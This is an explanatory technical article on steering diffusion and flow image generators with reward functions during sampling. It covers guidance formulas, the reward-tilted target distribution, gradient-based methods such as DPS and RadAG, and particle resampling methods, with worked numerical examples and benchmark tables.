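# Reward Steering of Image Generators at Sampling Time and the Misuse of Realistic Fake Images

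## How a diffusion model makes an image and what it means to steer one

Reward steering is a family of techniques for controlling an image generator while it produces an image. The user supplies a scoring program alongside the prompt. The program scores the partly made image, and the sampling procedure favours whatever scores well. This makes the finished image more likely to meet a requirement, such as containing exactly five apples or having the dog on the left. Steering requires no retraining and leaves the generator's files unchanged. The same control could help people make fake photographs, a risk that Yoon, Min and colleagues (2025) acknowledge for their own method in *Ψ-Sampler*.

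The research mostly concerns diffusion models, which turn random noise into a picture by removing the noise in many small steps. Running a trained generator is called "sampling", and steering intervenes in this process.

### From noise to picture

In *Denoising Diffusion Probabilistic Models*, Ho, Jain and Abbeel (2020) mixed a random amount of noise into each training image and trained a neural network to predict the added noise. The noise is Gaussian, meaning that each value in the image gets its own random number from a bell curve. After enough examples, the network can estimate which part of an image is noise, at any noise level.

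Sampling reverses this process. It begins with the starting noise, an array of random numbers with no picture in it. The network predicts the noise in the array, and the sampler subtracts a small share of that prediction, adds a little fresh noise, and feeds the slightly cleaner array back to the network. Ho and colleagues repeated this 1,000 times for each image. Each pass through the network is called a network evaluation, the usual unit for measuring how much computation sampling takes.

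A thousand passes per picture is slow. *Denoising Diffusion Implicit Models* (Song, Meng and Ermon, 2020) introduced a version of the process that produces good images 10 to 50 times faster and can leave out the fresh noise. Without fresh noise, nothing after the start is random, so the starting noise alone determines the picture for a given prompt and settings. Image software lets users fix the starting noise with a "seed" number.

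Flow models also turn noise into images, but they learn a smooth path from noise to data and follow it without randomness. *Parallel Tempering Initial Sampling in Inference-Time Reward Alignment* (2026) explains that a matching random process passes through the same distributions of half-noisy images. Steering methods for diffusion models therefore carry over to flow models, and "diffusion model" here covers both. The FLUX generators from the German company Black Forest Labs, which are often used in steering experiments and come up often below, are flow models.

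One by-product of denoising matters more for steering than anything else. At any step the half-noisy image is a known mixture:

noisy image = a · (clean image) + b · (noise)

The noise schedule fixes a and b for every step. Once the network has predicted the noise, simple rearrangement gives a guess at the finished picture:

clean estimate = (noisy image − b · predicted noise) / a

This clean estimate is an average of all the pictures that could have led to the current noisy array, each weighted by its probability. Early in the run, very different pictures are still possible, so their average is blurry. Near the end, the remaining possibilities hardly differ, and the estimate is almost the final image. A program built to score photographs can score even a blurry estimate, but it cannot do much with an array of static. Yoon and colleagues point out that recent models distilled to work in fewer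 steps give clearer estimates early on, which makes early scores more trustworthy.

Current generators rarely denoise pixels. In *High-Resolution Image Synthesis with Latent Diffusion Models*, Rombach, Blattmann and colleagues (2021) noted that the best pixel-based models of the time took 150 to 1,000 GPU days to train, and that most of the detail they modelled was imperceptible. They first trained two separate networks, an encoder that shrinks a picture to a much smaller array and a decoder that turns the array back into a picture. All the denoising then happens on the small array, and the decoder runs once, at the end. For FLUX, Yoon and colleagues give the size of the starting noise as 65,536 numbers. The decoder limits the quality of the result, since no image can be sharper than the decoder can rebuild it, as *Scaling Rectified Flow Transformers for High-Resolution Image Synthesis* (2024),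 the paper behind Stable Diffusion 3, states. The decoder also adds computation to steering, because a scoring program that reads pixels needs it every time it scores a clean estimate.

The image network uses the text prompt at every denoising step. A language network converts the words into arrays of numbers, and layers inside the image network let each part of the picture draw on the words relevant to it. Rombach and colleagues used cross-attention for this. The language network can be large. Black Forest Labs' *FLUX.2* (2025) describes a generator coupled to a 24-billion-parameter model that handles both text and images.

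### The steering that almost everyone already uses

Left to itself, a prompted diffusion model follows the prompt only loosely. The standard cure is classifier-free guidance, which Ho and Salimans (2022), in *Classifier-Free Diffusion Guidance*, devised and which most users know as a slider for prompt strength or "guidance scale". During training, Ho and Salimans blanked out the image's label at random, so that a single network learned to predict noise both with and without a description. During sampling they asked it for both predictions at every step. In the notation of *A Review on Generative AI For Text-To-Image and Image-To-Image Generation* (2025), the sampler then uses

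prediction = (without prompt) + s · [(with prompt) − (without prompt)]

The bracketed term is the difference between the predictions with and without the prompt. At s = 1, the formula gives the ordinary prompted prediction. Above 1, it pushes the image further in the direction the prompt was already moving it. Ho and Salimans write the same formula with a weight w, where s = 1 + w. The example settings in Black Forest Labs' *FLUX.2 klein base 4B* model card are a guidance scale of 4.0 and 50 steps, which take 100 network evaluations because each step needs two predictions.

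Stronger guidance makes images match the prompt better but resemble one another more, a tradeoff that *Generative Models* (2026) also describes. Ho and Salimans illustrate it with a toy example of three overlapping clouds of points, one for each class. As guidance increases, each cloud moves away from the other two and shrinks into a small region where its class is unmistakable. In the same way, stronger guidance makes a typical image of a dog more distinctly doglike and eliminates borderline cases.

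Some newer models don't let users adjust guidance. According to the *FLUX.2 Klein* documentation from Prodia, a company that hosts image models, guidance is built into the fast, distilled versions during training but remains adjustable in the slower base versions.

### What a reward adds to a prompt, and why not simply retrain

Users can only prompt for things that the generator has learned to connect with words, and they can't control how well it learned them. A reward, by contrast, is a number that a scoring program gives to an image, higher when the image has more of the wanted property. Nearly any program can do the scoring. Yoon and colleagues used three kinds of reward, which measured whether objects sit inside boxes that the user has drawn, whether the number of objects is right, and how attractive the picture is. *Stitched Value Model for Diffusion Alignment* (2026) adds rewards for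 human preference and physical consistency.

Preference rewards are learned from people's choices between pairs of images. *Alignment of Diffusion Models* (Liu, Shao and colleagues, 2024) explains that the usual training method assumes the probability of someone preferring image A to image B depends only on the difference between their scores, through an S-shaped curve. If the scores are equal, people should choose each image half the time. If A scores one point higher, they should choose it about 73% of the time. Because the reward is a statistical summary of taste, the score can rise without the picture getting better, which is called reward hacking.

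Retraining can use the same rewards. It changes the generator's weights, the billions of numbers set during training, so that it tends to produce high-scoring images. *Risk-Averse Inference-Time Diffusion Model Alignment with Finite-Sample Guarantees* (2026) describes two well-known versions. DDPO treats denoising as a chain of decisions and reinforces those that led to good scores, while DRaFT works backward through the sampling run to calculate how each weight affected the reward. A lighter variant trains an adapter, a small add-on file that enables the generator to reproduce a particular person, object or style.

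*Test-Time Weak-to-Strong Alignment* (2026) notes a drawback of retraining, which is that every new model, reward or version needs its own training run. Yoon and colleagues add that retrained models tend to lose variety. Steering avoids the training run but requires extra network evaluations and calls to the scoring program for each image. Somebody who needs a million catalogue pictures in one house style would presumably retrain, but there is little reason to do so for a single picture with an awkward arrangement of objects.

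In practice, retraining and steering are used together. Uehara, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Inference-Time Alignment in Diffusion Models with Reward-Guided Generation*, recommend steering models that have already been retrained when the reward is accurate enough to be worth optimizing further. Many public generators are retrained before release. Stable Diffusion 3, for example, went through preference training, according to Liu and colleagues.

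### The target

If the only aim were a high score, the sampler could chase whatever array of pixels the scoring program likes best, and that array need not look like a picture at all. Researchers therefore aim for a compromise. Write p(x) for the probability that the original generator produces image x, and r(x) for the reward. The target is

p*(x) = p(x) · exp(β · r(x)) / Z

This is the reward-tilted distribution, which reweights the generator's images so that high-reward ones are more likely. The steering strength β sets how heavily the reward counts, and Z is the constant that makes the probabilities add up to one. At β = 0, the generator's distribution is unchanged. Yoon and colleagues and Uehara and colleagues both write 1/α for β, and *Best-of-N Guidance for Test-time Diffusion Alignment* (2026) writes λ. A value of β means little without the reward it goes with, since doubling every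 score has the same effect as doubling β.

Suppose a user prompts the base model for a red chair to the left of a blue table, and it gets the layout right in 2% of its images. The scoring program returns 1 if the layout is right and 0 otherwise. Tilting multiplies the weight of every correct image by e^β and leaves the others unchanged, so the share of correct images becomes 0.02·e^β / (0.02·e^β + 0.98).

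| β | Extra weight on a correct image | Share of correct images | Distance from the base model (KL) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | ×1 | 2% | 0 |
| 1 | ×2.7 | 5% | 0.02 |
| 4 | ×55 | 53% | 1.38 |
| 10 | ×22,026 | 99.8% | 3.89 |

The last column is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, or KL, the standard measure of how far one distribution has moved from another. It is the average, over the images the steered model produces, of the logarithm of how many times more likely each image is under steering than under the base model. KL is zero if the two models behave identically, and it grows as the steered model produces more images that the base model rarely makes.

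KL also explains why the target has this form and no other. Uehara and colleagues, like Yoon and colleagues, set the problem up as choosing the distribution q that maximises

(average reward under q) − (1/β) · KL(q from p)

The first term rises with the scores, and the second, which Uehara and colleagues label "naturalness", penalizes departures from the original generator. The whole expression equals (1/β) · [log Z − KL(q from p*)]. Log Z does not depend on q, and a KL divergence is never negative and is zero only when its two distributions are identical, so the best q is exactly p*.

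In the chair and table example with β = 4, the score is the average reward minus a quarter of the KL. The unchanged model scores 0.02. A distribution that always gives a correct layout has a reward of 1 and a KL of 3.91, so it also scores 0.02. The tilted distribution has an average reward of 0.53 and a KL of 1.38, so it scores 0.18, the highest score possible.

Ordinary conditioning is a special case. If the reward is the logarithm of the probability that a classifier assigns to the label "dog", and β = 1, the exponential cancels the logarithm. Uehara and colleagues use Bayes' theorem to show that the target is then the distribution of dog pictures. The ideal version of classifier-free guidance is also a tilt. It samples in proportion to p(x given prompt) · p(prompt given x)^w, where the reward measures how recognisably the image matches its prompt and w sets the strength. However, Ho and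 Salimans note that a real network's predictions do not in general correspond to any classifier, so the formula inspired the method but does not strictly describe it.

Instead of steering, a user could keep generating images from the base model until one is correct. With a 2% success rate, 35 attempts give a slightly better than even chance of at least one correct picture. Perfect steering at β = 4 gives the same odds on the first attempt. But a steered image takes more computation than a plain one, and if it takes as much as 35 plain ones, the user has gained nothing.

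Steering with this all-or-nothing reward also leaves the relative proportions of the correct images unchanged. If a tenth of the base model's correct images would pass for photographs, a tenth of the steered model's correct images will too. Steering improves realism only if the reward depends on realism or on something correlated with it.

The formula also implies a harder limit, because p*(x) is zero wherever p(x) is zero, whatever the value of β. If a generator cannot draw a certain obscure building, steering will not enable it to. (Strictly, a process built on Gaussian noise gives almost every array some tiny probability, so "cannot" here means too rarely for any search to find.) But steering can make rare images much more common. At β = 10, a layout that appears in one in a million images would appear in about 2% of them if sampling from p* were exact. Retraining and adapters change p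 itself, so they can enable the generator to draw things it could not before.

Real samplers only approximate the target distribution. The reward is defined on the finished image, and *Best-of-N Guidance for Test-time Diffusion Alignment* points out that this makes it not obvious how to change a step in the middle of denoising. In principle, the exact rule is to weight each possible next step by the average of exp(β · r) over the finished images the base model could produce from it. If two next steps are equally likely under the base model, but one leads to a correct layout 30% of the time and the other 1% of the time, their averages at β = 4 are 17.1 and 1.5, so an exact sampler would take the first about eleven times as often. Uehara and colleagues cite a proof that following this rule at every step produces exactly the tilted distribution.

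Computing that average is the hard part. One can finish the picture many times from each half-made state and average the scores, but this is slow, and successes may be too rare to show up. At the start of the run in the chair example, ten trial endings would contain no correct layout about 82% of the time. *How to Guide Your Flow* (2026) identifies such rare high-reward endings as the reason these estimates vary so much. The popular shortcut is to score the clean estimate and use that score as the forecast, which needs only one ending. But the clean estimate is a blurred average of the possible endings, and its score can differ a good deal from the average of their scores. The blur is worst early in the run, when the choice of layout is still open.

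### Open weights and hosted services

Nearly all of this happens during the sampling run, so it matters who has access to it. A model has open weights if anyone can download its files and run them on their own machine. The user's code can then read the array after every step, decode the clean estimate, replace the starting noise, or calculate how a change in the array would affect the reward. A hosted service runs the model on the company's computers and sends back a finished picture.

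The newest FLUX model is hosted. Black Forest Labs' *Introducing FLUX 3.1 Image* (2026) lists what a customer can supply: a prompt, reference images, a mask over the area to change, boxes showing where objects should go, and a choice between a fast and a higher-quality mode. The list does not include a half-denoised array. The boxes do cover some of what early steering papers aimed for, since a user who wanted the chair to the left of the table could draw a box for it there.

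One company may offer both hosted access and model weights, sometimes for the same model. The FLUX.2 family included a hosted version that let developers control only two parts of the process, the number of steps and the guidance scale, and a 32-billion-parameter version with downloadable weights. Companies can also license weights for the newest models and run them in-house. Models with open weights can still be closed in other respects. The European Open Source AI Index's *FLUX* entry records that the downloadable FLUX.2 model sits behind an access gate, carries a non-commercial licence and comes with no list of its training data. Having the files is what matters technically for steering, though the licence terms determine what a user may do with them.

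Downloadable models are no longer much worse than hosted ones. Black Forest Labs' *FLUX 3 Image Klein* (2026), released in October, has 5.6 billion parameters and runs on gaming graphics cards with as little as 8 GB of memory. It rates above FLUX.2 [pro], a hosted model the company had launched less than a year earlier. Klein comes in a base version that takes 50 steps and a distilled version that takes 16. The distilled version is faster but gives a steering method fewer chances to intervene.

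Customers of a hosted service can still use one method that doesn't require access to the model's internals. They can generate many images, score the finished files with a program and keep the one that scores highest. Uehara and colleagues call this best-of-N and describe it as the simplest method, though an inefficient one when the wanted property is rare. At the fast-mode price of 1.5 cents for a one-megapixel image, the 35 attempts in the chair example would cost about 53 cents. On a home computer with an RTX 4070 graphics card, the distilled Klein model would generate them in roughly five minutes.

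## Steering with gradients during denoising

Best-of-N uses the scoring program only to rank finished pictures. Anyone who has the model's files can also use the program to work out how to change a picture while it is still half noise. They do this with the gradient of the reward, which lists how fast the score would rise if each number in the noisy array went up slightly. For a FLUX array of 65,536 numbers, testing them one at a time would take 65,536 trials. Backpropagation, the procedure used to train neural networks, finds every entry in a single backward pass through the calculation that produced the score.

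### One guided step

In a guided step, the network makes its usual prediction from the half-noisy array, and the sampler uses it to form the clean estimate. The decoder turns the estimate into pixels, and the scoring program scores them. Backpropagation then works back through the scoring program, the decoder and the generator to compute the gradient of the score with respect to the noisy array. The sampler takes its usual denoising step, adds a small multiple of this gradient, and starts the next step from the result.

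For a flow model, in the notation of Jeon and Kim (2026), in *RadAG*, the calculation is

ẑ = z − t · v

g = gradient of R(D(ẑ), c) with respect to z

z′ = z + (t′ − t) · v + λ · g

z is the current noisy array, and t is its noise level, which runs from 1 (pure noise) to 0 (finished). v is the network's output, an estimate of the noise minus the clean image, and ẑ is the estimate of the clean image. D is the decoder, c the prompt, R the reward and g the gradient. z′ is the next array, at the lower noise level t′. λ sets the size of the nudge, and λ = 0 gives ordinary sampling.

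For example, a single number in the array might have z = 0.40 and v = 0.60 at t = 0.5. Its clean estimate is 0.10. An ordinary step to t′ = 0.4 would move the number to 0.34. If its gradient is 2 and λ is 0.01, the guided step moves it to 0.36.

The nudge approximates the exact rule for the reward-tilted distribution, which uses the gradient of the logarithm of the average of exp(β · r) over every possible ending. If the one clean estimate replaces all the endings, the logarithm and exponential cancel, leaving β · g, so λ is β times a factor that depends on the noise level. In practice, users tune λ by trial and error. Razafindralambo, Precioso and colleagues (2026) acknowledge in *Towards More General Control of Diffusion Models Using Jeffrey Guidance* that a sampler that takes this shortcut does not follow the path that leads to the target distribution.

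### From one classifier to any differentiable score

The first widely used version did not use the clean estimate. Dhariwal and Nichol (2021), in *Diffusion Models Beat GANs on Image Synthesis*, steered with a classifier, a network that assigns labels such as "Pembroke Welsh corgi" to images. Classifiers trained on ordinary photographs work poorly on noisy images, so they trained their own on images with added noise. The backward pass then went only through the classifier, so each step took fairly little compute. But the method accepted only class labels, and a new set of labels required training a new classifier on noisy images.

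Their corgi experiment shows how much the gradient's strength matters. At a gradient scale of 1, the classifier gave the finished images about a 50% chance of belonging to the right class, but they did not look like a match. At a scale of 10, that probability rose to nearly 100% and the images looked much more like corgis. The larger scale also reduced variety. Across all classes, the share of generated images that fell within the range of real photographs rose from 0.56 to 0.76, while the share of real photographs that fell within the range of generated images dropped from 0.65 to 0.44.

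Diffusion posterior sampling (DPS), from 2022, scored the clean estimate instead, so the scoring program no longer had to work on noisy images. DPS was a method for repairing images, and its reward measured how closely the clean estimate, after the same blurring or other damage, matched the user's damaged picture. It could handle non-uniform blur and even phase retrieval, which reconstructs an image from measurements that have lost part of the information about its frequencies.

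In *Universal Guidance for Diffusion Models*, Bansal, Chu and colleagues (2023) extended the idea to almost any existing vision network. They steered Stable Diffusion with CLIP, which measures how well a picture matches a text, and with networks for segmentation (labelling the region each pixel belongs to), object detection and face recognition. A month later, Yu, Wang and colleagues (2023) introduced *FreeDoM*, which accepts text, segmentation maps, sketches, facial landmarks, face identity and the style of a reference picture. They could also add several rewards together, each with its own weight, but they warn that conflicting rewards may give poor images.

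Yu and colleagues used 1,000 segmentation maps, 1,000 sketches and 1,000 text prompts to compare FreeDoM with TediGAN, a face generator trained for such conditions. FreeDoM's faces matched all three kinds of condition more closely. However, the researchers measured the match the same way the steering reward does, which favours the steered images. FID, a standard measure of the distance between generated and real image collections, is better evidence. Lower is better, and FreeDoM's FID was clearly lower for sketches (71 against 91) and text (56 against 72), and about equal to TediGAN's for segmentation maps.

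### Blur, strength and cost

Guidance helps more at some steps than at others because early estimates of the clean image are blurred. Yu and colleagues divide sampling into a chaotic stage, where guidance can do little, a semantic stage, where most of the content takes shape, and a refinement stage, where little changes. Razafindralambo and colleagues note that some methods therefore apply guidance only within a window of steps.

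A stronger nudge does not solve the problem, because the network learned to denoise noisy versions of real pictures, and a large nudge can produce an array unlike any of them. The network's next prediction is then unreliable, and the following step builds on the error. *Noise-Adaptive Diffusion Sampling for Inverse Problems Without Task-Specific Tuning* (2026) describes artefacts accumulating in this way. Bansal and colleagues tried lowering the strength, but found that for complex rewards, sometimes no setting produced a picture that both looked real and met the requirement.

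To address this, they added fresh noise to the array after each guided step and took the step again, which gave the network more chances to produce a picture that satisfied the reward and still looked natural. For CLIP rewards, they took each step eight times. Yu and colleagues also repeated steps, but only in the semantic stage, because repetition elsewhere hardly changed the result. On one RTX 3090 graphics card, FreeDoM took about 84 seconds to make a 512-pixel-square image, compared with about 40 minutes for Universal Guidance. Both methods later scored below the unsteered model on GenEval, a benchmark that checks whether pictures contain the objects their prompts describe.

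A high score can also be misleading. Ho and Salimans pointed out that following a classifier's gradient resembles an adversarial attack, in which someone makes tiny changes to an image to fool a classifier. Dhariwal and Nichol reported that they could raise the gradient scale tenfold without producing adversarial images, though they had trained their classifier on noisy images for this purpose. But more recently, Razafindralambo and colleagues steered toward the image features that FID uses and lowered FID substantially, with no clear change in the pictures.

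The reward must also be differentiable, meaning that a small change in the picture produces a small change in the score that backpropagation can calculate. The all-or-nothing reward in the chair and table example is not differentiable in this way. Changing one pixel slightly almost never changes the score, so the gradient is zero and gives no direction. A gradient method would need a smoother substitute, such as an object detector's confidence that there is a chair on the left. Counting has the same problem because the number of apples in a picture is always a whole number.

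The backward pass through the generator also slows sampling. Jeon and Kim timed DPS on FLUX.2-klein-4B, a four-step model with 4 billion parameters. Each steered image took 2.75 seconds, compared with 0.61 for an unsteered one. The backward pass took 1.13 of the 2.75 seconds, about twice as long as the forward pass.

Passing the gradient back through the denoiser may also protect the image, although some methods skip this pass and apply the gradient for the clean estimate directly to the noisy array. Wang, Ye and colleagues (2026), in *Variational Optimal Control for Diffusion Guidance*, analysed a simplified case in which all realistic images lie in a flat subspace, like a sheet of paper in a room. If the denoiser is perfect, this pass removes everything in the gradient that points off the sheet. Real images do not lie on a flat sheet and real denoisers are imperfect, so the filtering is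 only partial in practice, which is consistent with the artefacts that strong guidance still produces.

### RadAG

RadAG, published by Jeon and Kim in November 2026, keeps an exact gradient but shortens the backward pass. It has the same form as classifier-free guidance, but it moves the image away from a prediction deliberately changed to lower its reward, rather than from the prediction made without a prompt.

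RadAG makes that worse prediction by disturbing the network's attention. A FLUX.2-klein model is a stack of blocks, and attention in each block determines how much each image patch and each word draws on the others. The block first computes raw attention scores, then turns them into shares that add up to one. Jeon and Kim measured how sensitive the reward was to these raw scores for 100 captions. For patches on an object, between 45% and 55% of the sensitivity fell on the same object, depending on the measure, although the objects covered only 15% of the picture on average. Changing attention there should therefore strongly affect the reward.

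Each step then proceeds as follows:

1. The network makes its normal prediction, v. RadAG saves the input to one late block, which is followed by only a few others.
2. The sampler forms, decodes and scores the clean estimate. The backward pass runs from the score to the attention scores in the chosen block and stops there.
3. RadAG shifts those attention scores in the direction that lowers the reward. It reruns the network from the saved input, which gives the worse prediction, v_adv.
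4. The sampler takes its step with v + w · (v − v_adv) in place of v. The weight w was 1 in the main tests.

Only the last 4 of 25 blocks run again in the 4B model, and the last 5 of 32 in the 9B model. Jeon and Kim prove that if a small disturbance lowers the reward of the clean estimate by some amount, moving away from it raises the reward by about w times that amount. The proof applies only as the disturbance shrinks toward zero, so it does not guarantee an improvement at the strengths they used. They tuned those strengths on 100 separate captions.

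An alternative is to shift attention in the direction that raises the reward, then move toward the resulting prediction. The two methods are equivalent to a first approximation, and they performed about equally well on FLUX.2-klein-4B. On the older generator SDXL, however, moving toward the better prediction did much worse, scoring 22.9 on the steering reward compared with 24.6.

The main tests used 5,000 captions from COCO, a collection of everyday photographs, and generated 512×512-pixel images in four steps. The two rewards were PickScore, a model of human preferences between images, and the LAION aesthetic predictor, which estimates how attractive an image is. Among the rival methods, NoiseTilt applies the gradient through the random noise added at each step, while SVDD-PM draws five candidates at each step and keeps the best, without using a gradient. The table gives the average score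 on the reward used for steering.

| Method | PickScore, 4B | PickScore, 9B | Aesthetic, 4B | Aesthetic, 9B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unsteered | 22.89 | 23.07 | 5.29 | 5.40 |
| DPS | 23.03 | 23.21 | 5.34 | 5.43 |
| SVDD-PM | 23.39 | 23.60 | 5.57 | 5.67 |
| FreeDoM | 24.21 | 24.00 | 6.15 | 6.09 |
| NoiseTilt | 24.95 | 24.65 | 6.38 | 6.26 |
| RadAG | 25.29 | 25.48 | 6.52 | 6.62 |

RadAG had the highest score in every column and took 30–65% less time than the other reward-based methods. With PickScore, RadAG took 1.91 seconds per image on the 4B model and 2.80 on the 9B model, compared with 2.75 and 4.66 for DPS. It made the backward pass through the generator more than six times faster. The decoder and the scoring program take up about half of RadAG's remaining time on the 4B model, so shortening the generator's backward pass further would save little time.

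The saving does not extend to memory. RadAG's peak memory use was 35.8 GiB when generating four images at a time on the 4B model, slightly more than DPS, while SVDD-PM needed 13.2 GiB. Somebody with an ordinary gaming card would still have trouble running RadAG at that batch size.

RadAG also improved on the unsteered model when scored by held-out rewards, which were not used for steering, so it was not simply exploiting one scorer. But the gains from aesthetic steering are harder to credit to the reward. On the 9B model, RadAG raised the held-out Q-Align aesthetic score from 3.07 to 3.36, while SEG, which smooths attention without using a reward, raised it to 3.47.

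RadAG's advantage also depends on the generator. On Stable Diffusion 3 Medium, with 25 steps, FreeDoM reached a higher PickScore than RadAG (25.6 against 25.3) but took 17.1 seconds per image, compared with 7.5 for RadAG. On SDXL, RadAG took about as long as DPS and scored slightly lower. Because SDXL has a different layout, the best place to disturb attention is the middle of the network, so the backward pass still has to cross the whole second half.

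### Steering without a gradient at all

RadAG still needs a differentiable reward. *Concept Guidance* (Röhrich, Hans and colleagues, 2026) avoids both that requirement and the backward pass by scoring images in advance. The method skips each layer of the generator in turn, steers test images away from the resulting predictions, and scores the images for a property such as legible text or well-formed hands. The scores show which layers matter most for the property. During later sampling, the method makes extra predictions with those layers skipped and steers away from a weighted average of them. The scoring program need not be differentiable because it runs only during the preparation, which users do once for each model and property.

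Röhrich and colleagues report an average improvement of 8.1% over classifier-free guidance across four generators. Much of that comes from a 42% improvement in hands on PixArt-α. The gains average 3.6% on the other three generators, Stable Diffusion 3, Stable Diffusion 3.5 and FLUX.1-dev. Aesthetic scores rose by 3.2% on FLUX.1-dev, while RadAG raised them by about 23% on the FLUX.2-klein models, but the comparison is rough because the generators and settings differ. Concept Guidance suits general faults that recur across pictures, such as malformed hands. It cannot check whether a chair is on the left, because no scoring program evaluates the picture during generation.

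## Steering by keeping the best of several partial images

An all-or-nothing score, such as whether the chair is on the left, gives a gradient method no direction to follow, but it can still separate good pictures from bad ones. The methods below make several pictures for one prompt and use scores only to choose which to keep.

### Best-of-N

Best-of-N generates N finished images, each from its own starting noise, and keeps the one with the highest score. Kim, Shin and colleagues (2026) measured how much the extra images help in *Lookahead Sample Reward Guidance for Test-Time Scaling of Diffusion Models*. They used Stable Diffusion 1.5 and ImageReward, a model trained on people's preferences that scores images from about −2 to 2. A single image scored 0.00 on average. The best of two scored 0.41, the best of four 0.74, the best of eight 0.95 and the best of 64 1.35. Going from one image to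 two therefore raised the average score slightly more than going from eight to 64.

Best-of-N also stays fairly close to the base model. An image that scores higher than a fraction u of the base model's images becomes N · u^(N−1) times as likely under best-of-N. Averaging the logarithm of that factor over the images best-of-N selects gives a KL distance of log N − (N−1)/N, provided no two images tie. This distance is 0.64 for four images and 1.20 for eight. *CoDe* (Singh, Mukherjee and colleagues, 2025) cites several proofs that almost no method can achieve a higher reward at the same distance.

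Best-of-N wastes computation. If the chair is already fixed on the wrong side by step 30 of 100, the method still runs the other 70 steps.

### Judging particles before they are finished

Sequential Monte Carlo, a family of statistical methods built on repeated random draws, moves that effort to more promising pictures. Its particles are partly finished images that the sampler denoises side by side. One round goes as follows:

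1. The sampler denoises every particle for a number of steps.
2. It forms each particle's clean estimate, and the scoring program scores it.
3. Each particle gets a weight of exp(β · score), where β is the steering strength.
4. The sampler draws a new set of particles from the old one, with chances proportional to the weights. This is resampling. Strong particles may get several copies, and weak ones tend to disappear.
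5. Denoising continues from the new set until the next round.

Suppose four particles score 0.2, 0.5, 0.9 and 0.4, and β is 4.

| Particle | Score | Weight | Chance per draw | Expected copies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.2 | 2.2 | 4% | 0.17 |
| B | 0.5 | 7.4 | 14% | 0.58 |
| C | 0.9 | 36.6 | 72% | 2.86 |
| D | 0.4 | 5.0 | 10% | 0.39 |

With four independent draws, C fills all four places about 26% of the time and gets none less than 1% of the time. Some samplers space the draws evenly instead, which guarantees C two or three copies. C's chance per draw depends heavily on the steering strength β, and would be 36% at β = 1 and 97% at β = 10.

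Copies of a partial image start out identical and become different only because the sampler adds separate random noise to each one in later steps. Without this noise, four copies would end up as four identical pictures. Flow models therefore need the random version of their sampler for this kind of steering.

The scoring program can be a black box because the sampler uses only the number it returns. Singh and colleagues steered toward small JPEG files, a reward with no usable gradient. Yeh, Lee and Chen (2025), in *Training-Free Diffusion Model Alignment with Sampling Demons*, took scores from commercial vision-language models over the internet and from people looking at the pictures. Their method, Demon, mixes noises instead of copying particles. At each step it tries several sets of fresh noise, scores a preview of the image each would produce, then adds together the noises with above-average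 scores and subtracts the rest. Demon raised average scores on the LAION aesthetic predictor above 8, while Yeh and colleagues put the ceiling for best-of-N at about 6.5 on Stable Diffusion 1.4 and 7 on SDXL. However, Demon was steering toward the same score they reported.

Only the judge can be a black box, however, because resampling copies and deletes half-denoised arrays.

### Feynman-Kac steering

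A second round of resampling can count the reward twice. Particle C already received extra copies for its score of 0.9. If the next round weights it by its full score again, the effect is the same as setting β to 8.

Singhal, Horvitz and colleagues (2025), in *A General Framework for Inference-time Scaling and Steering of Diffusion Models*, address this with Feynman-Kac steering, named after a mathematical technique for simulating rare events. They call the weight at each round a potential and impose one rule: the potentials along a particle's whole path must multiply to exp(β · final reward). Any potentials that obey the rule approach the reward-tilted distribution as the number of particles grows. With only a few particles, the choice affects the results. Singhal and colleagues compared three:

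- **Difference:** exp(β · (score now − score at the previous round)). If C rises from 0.9 to 1.0, its new weight is only 1.5, while a particle that climbs from 0.5 to 0.9 gets 5.0. Multiplied together, the intermediate scores cancel and leave the final one.
- **Max:** exp(β · highest score so far). A particle keeps the benefit of an early high score.
- **Sum:** exp(β · total of all scores so far). This favours particles that have scored well throughout.

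The max and sum potentials count early scores repeatedly, so the last potential divides the excess back out. The difference potential has another weakness when the reward has an upper limit. A particle that reaches ImageReward's maximum early cannot improve further, so it loses out to worse particles that are still rising. In tests with four particles on Stable Diffusion 2.1, the average GenEval score was 61.6 with the max potential, 57.8 with the difference and 56.9 with the sum. (GenEval scores appear here on a 0–100 scale.)

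The user also chooses when to resample. The picture barely changes from one step to the next, so Singhal and colleagues resampled only every 20 steps in a run of 100. Resampling only in the first third of the run lowered the score on Stable Diffusion 1.4 from 52.6 to 48.1 but made almost no difference on SDXL. The drop on Stable Diffusion 1.4 would be expected if early clean estimates are too blurred to judge.

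A scoring network trained on noisy images is one way to get a better forecast than a score for the clean estimate. Singhal and colleagues tested this by steering a generator with no class labels toward one of 1,000 kinds of object. With clean estimates and the max potential, the classifier gave the results a 65% average probability of being the right kind. With the network trained on noisy images, this rose to 88%. But such a network needs its own training run, which makes steering less convenient.

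The main experiment used four particles, β = 10, ImageReward and the max potential, and returned the highest-scoring final image. The table gives GenEval scores. The retrained versions learned from people's preferences between pairs of images.

| Generator | Unsteered | Retrained | Best-of-4 | Feynman-Kac, 4 particles |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 1.5 | 44.8 | 46.7 | 52.4 | 54.6 |
| Stable Diffusion 2.1 | 51.0 | – | 61.7 | 62.9 |
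| SDXL | 55.7 | 58.1 | 63.5 | 64.9 |

Steering beat retraining by a wide margin, and with it Stable Diffusion 2.1 outperformed SDXL, a model three times its size. Singhal and colleagues report that, with the particles split between two graphics cards, the steered smaller model was also faster, taking 9.1 seconds against SDXL's 11.5. On one card, it took 17.4 seconds.

Best-of-4 achieved most of the improvement on its own. Resampling added between 1.2 and 2.2 points.

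Feynman-Kac steering also did better than following ImageReward's gradient. On Stable Diffusion 1.5, gradient guidance scored 45 in 20 seconds, while Feynman-Kac steering scored 54 in 8 seconds. Combining them scored 56 but took 55 seconds.

### Changing how particles move and how many survive

In basic Feynman-Kac steering, the reward does not affect a particle between resampling rounds. The Twisted Diffusion Sampler (TDS), an earlier method, requires a differentiable reward because it uses the reward's gradient to push every particle at every step. It then resamples with the difference potential. To correct the bias this push would introduce, TDS multiplies each weight by the probability of the step under the base model, divided by its probability under the guided one. A particle that scores well only because the gradient forced it into an unlikely step therefore loses most of its advantage.

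TDS was designed for conditions such as a class label. Gourabathina, Tonekaboni and colleagues (2026) write in *Diffusion Steering via Adaptive Reward Estimation and Resampling* that DAS applies sequential Monte Carlo to rewards more generally.

SVDD, mentioned earlier as a rival to RadAG, is much more selective. At every step, it keeps only the best candidate and discards the rest. With four candidates and 100 steps, generating one image takes nearly 400 calls to the scoring program.

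CoDe makes the severity of selection adjustable. It runs N continuations of the current image for a block of B steps, keeps the best and starts the next block from there. CoDe is the same as best-of-N when a block covers the whole run, and the same as SVDD when a block is a single step. With four continuations and blocks of 20 steps, a 100-step run would need 20 scoring calls.

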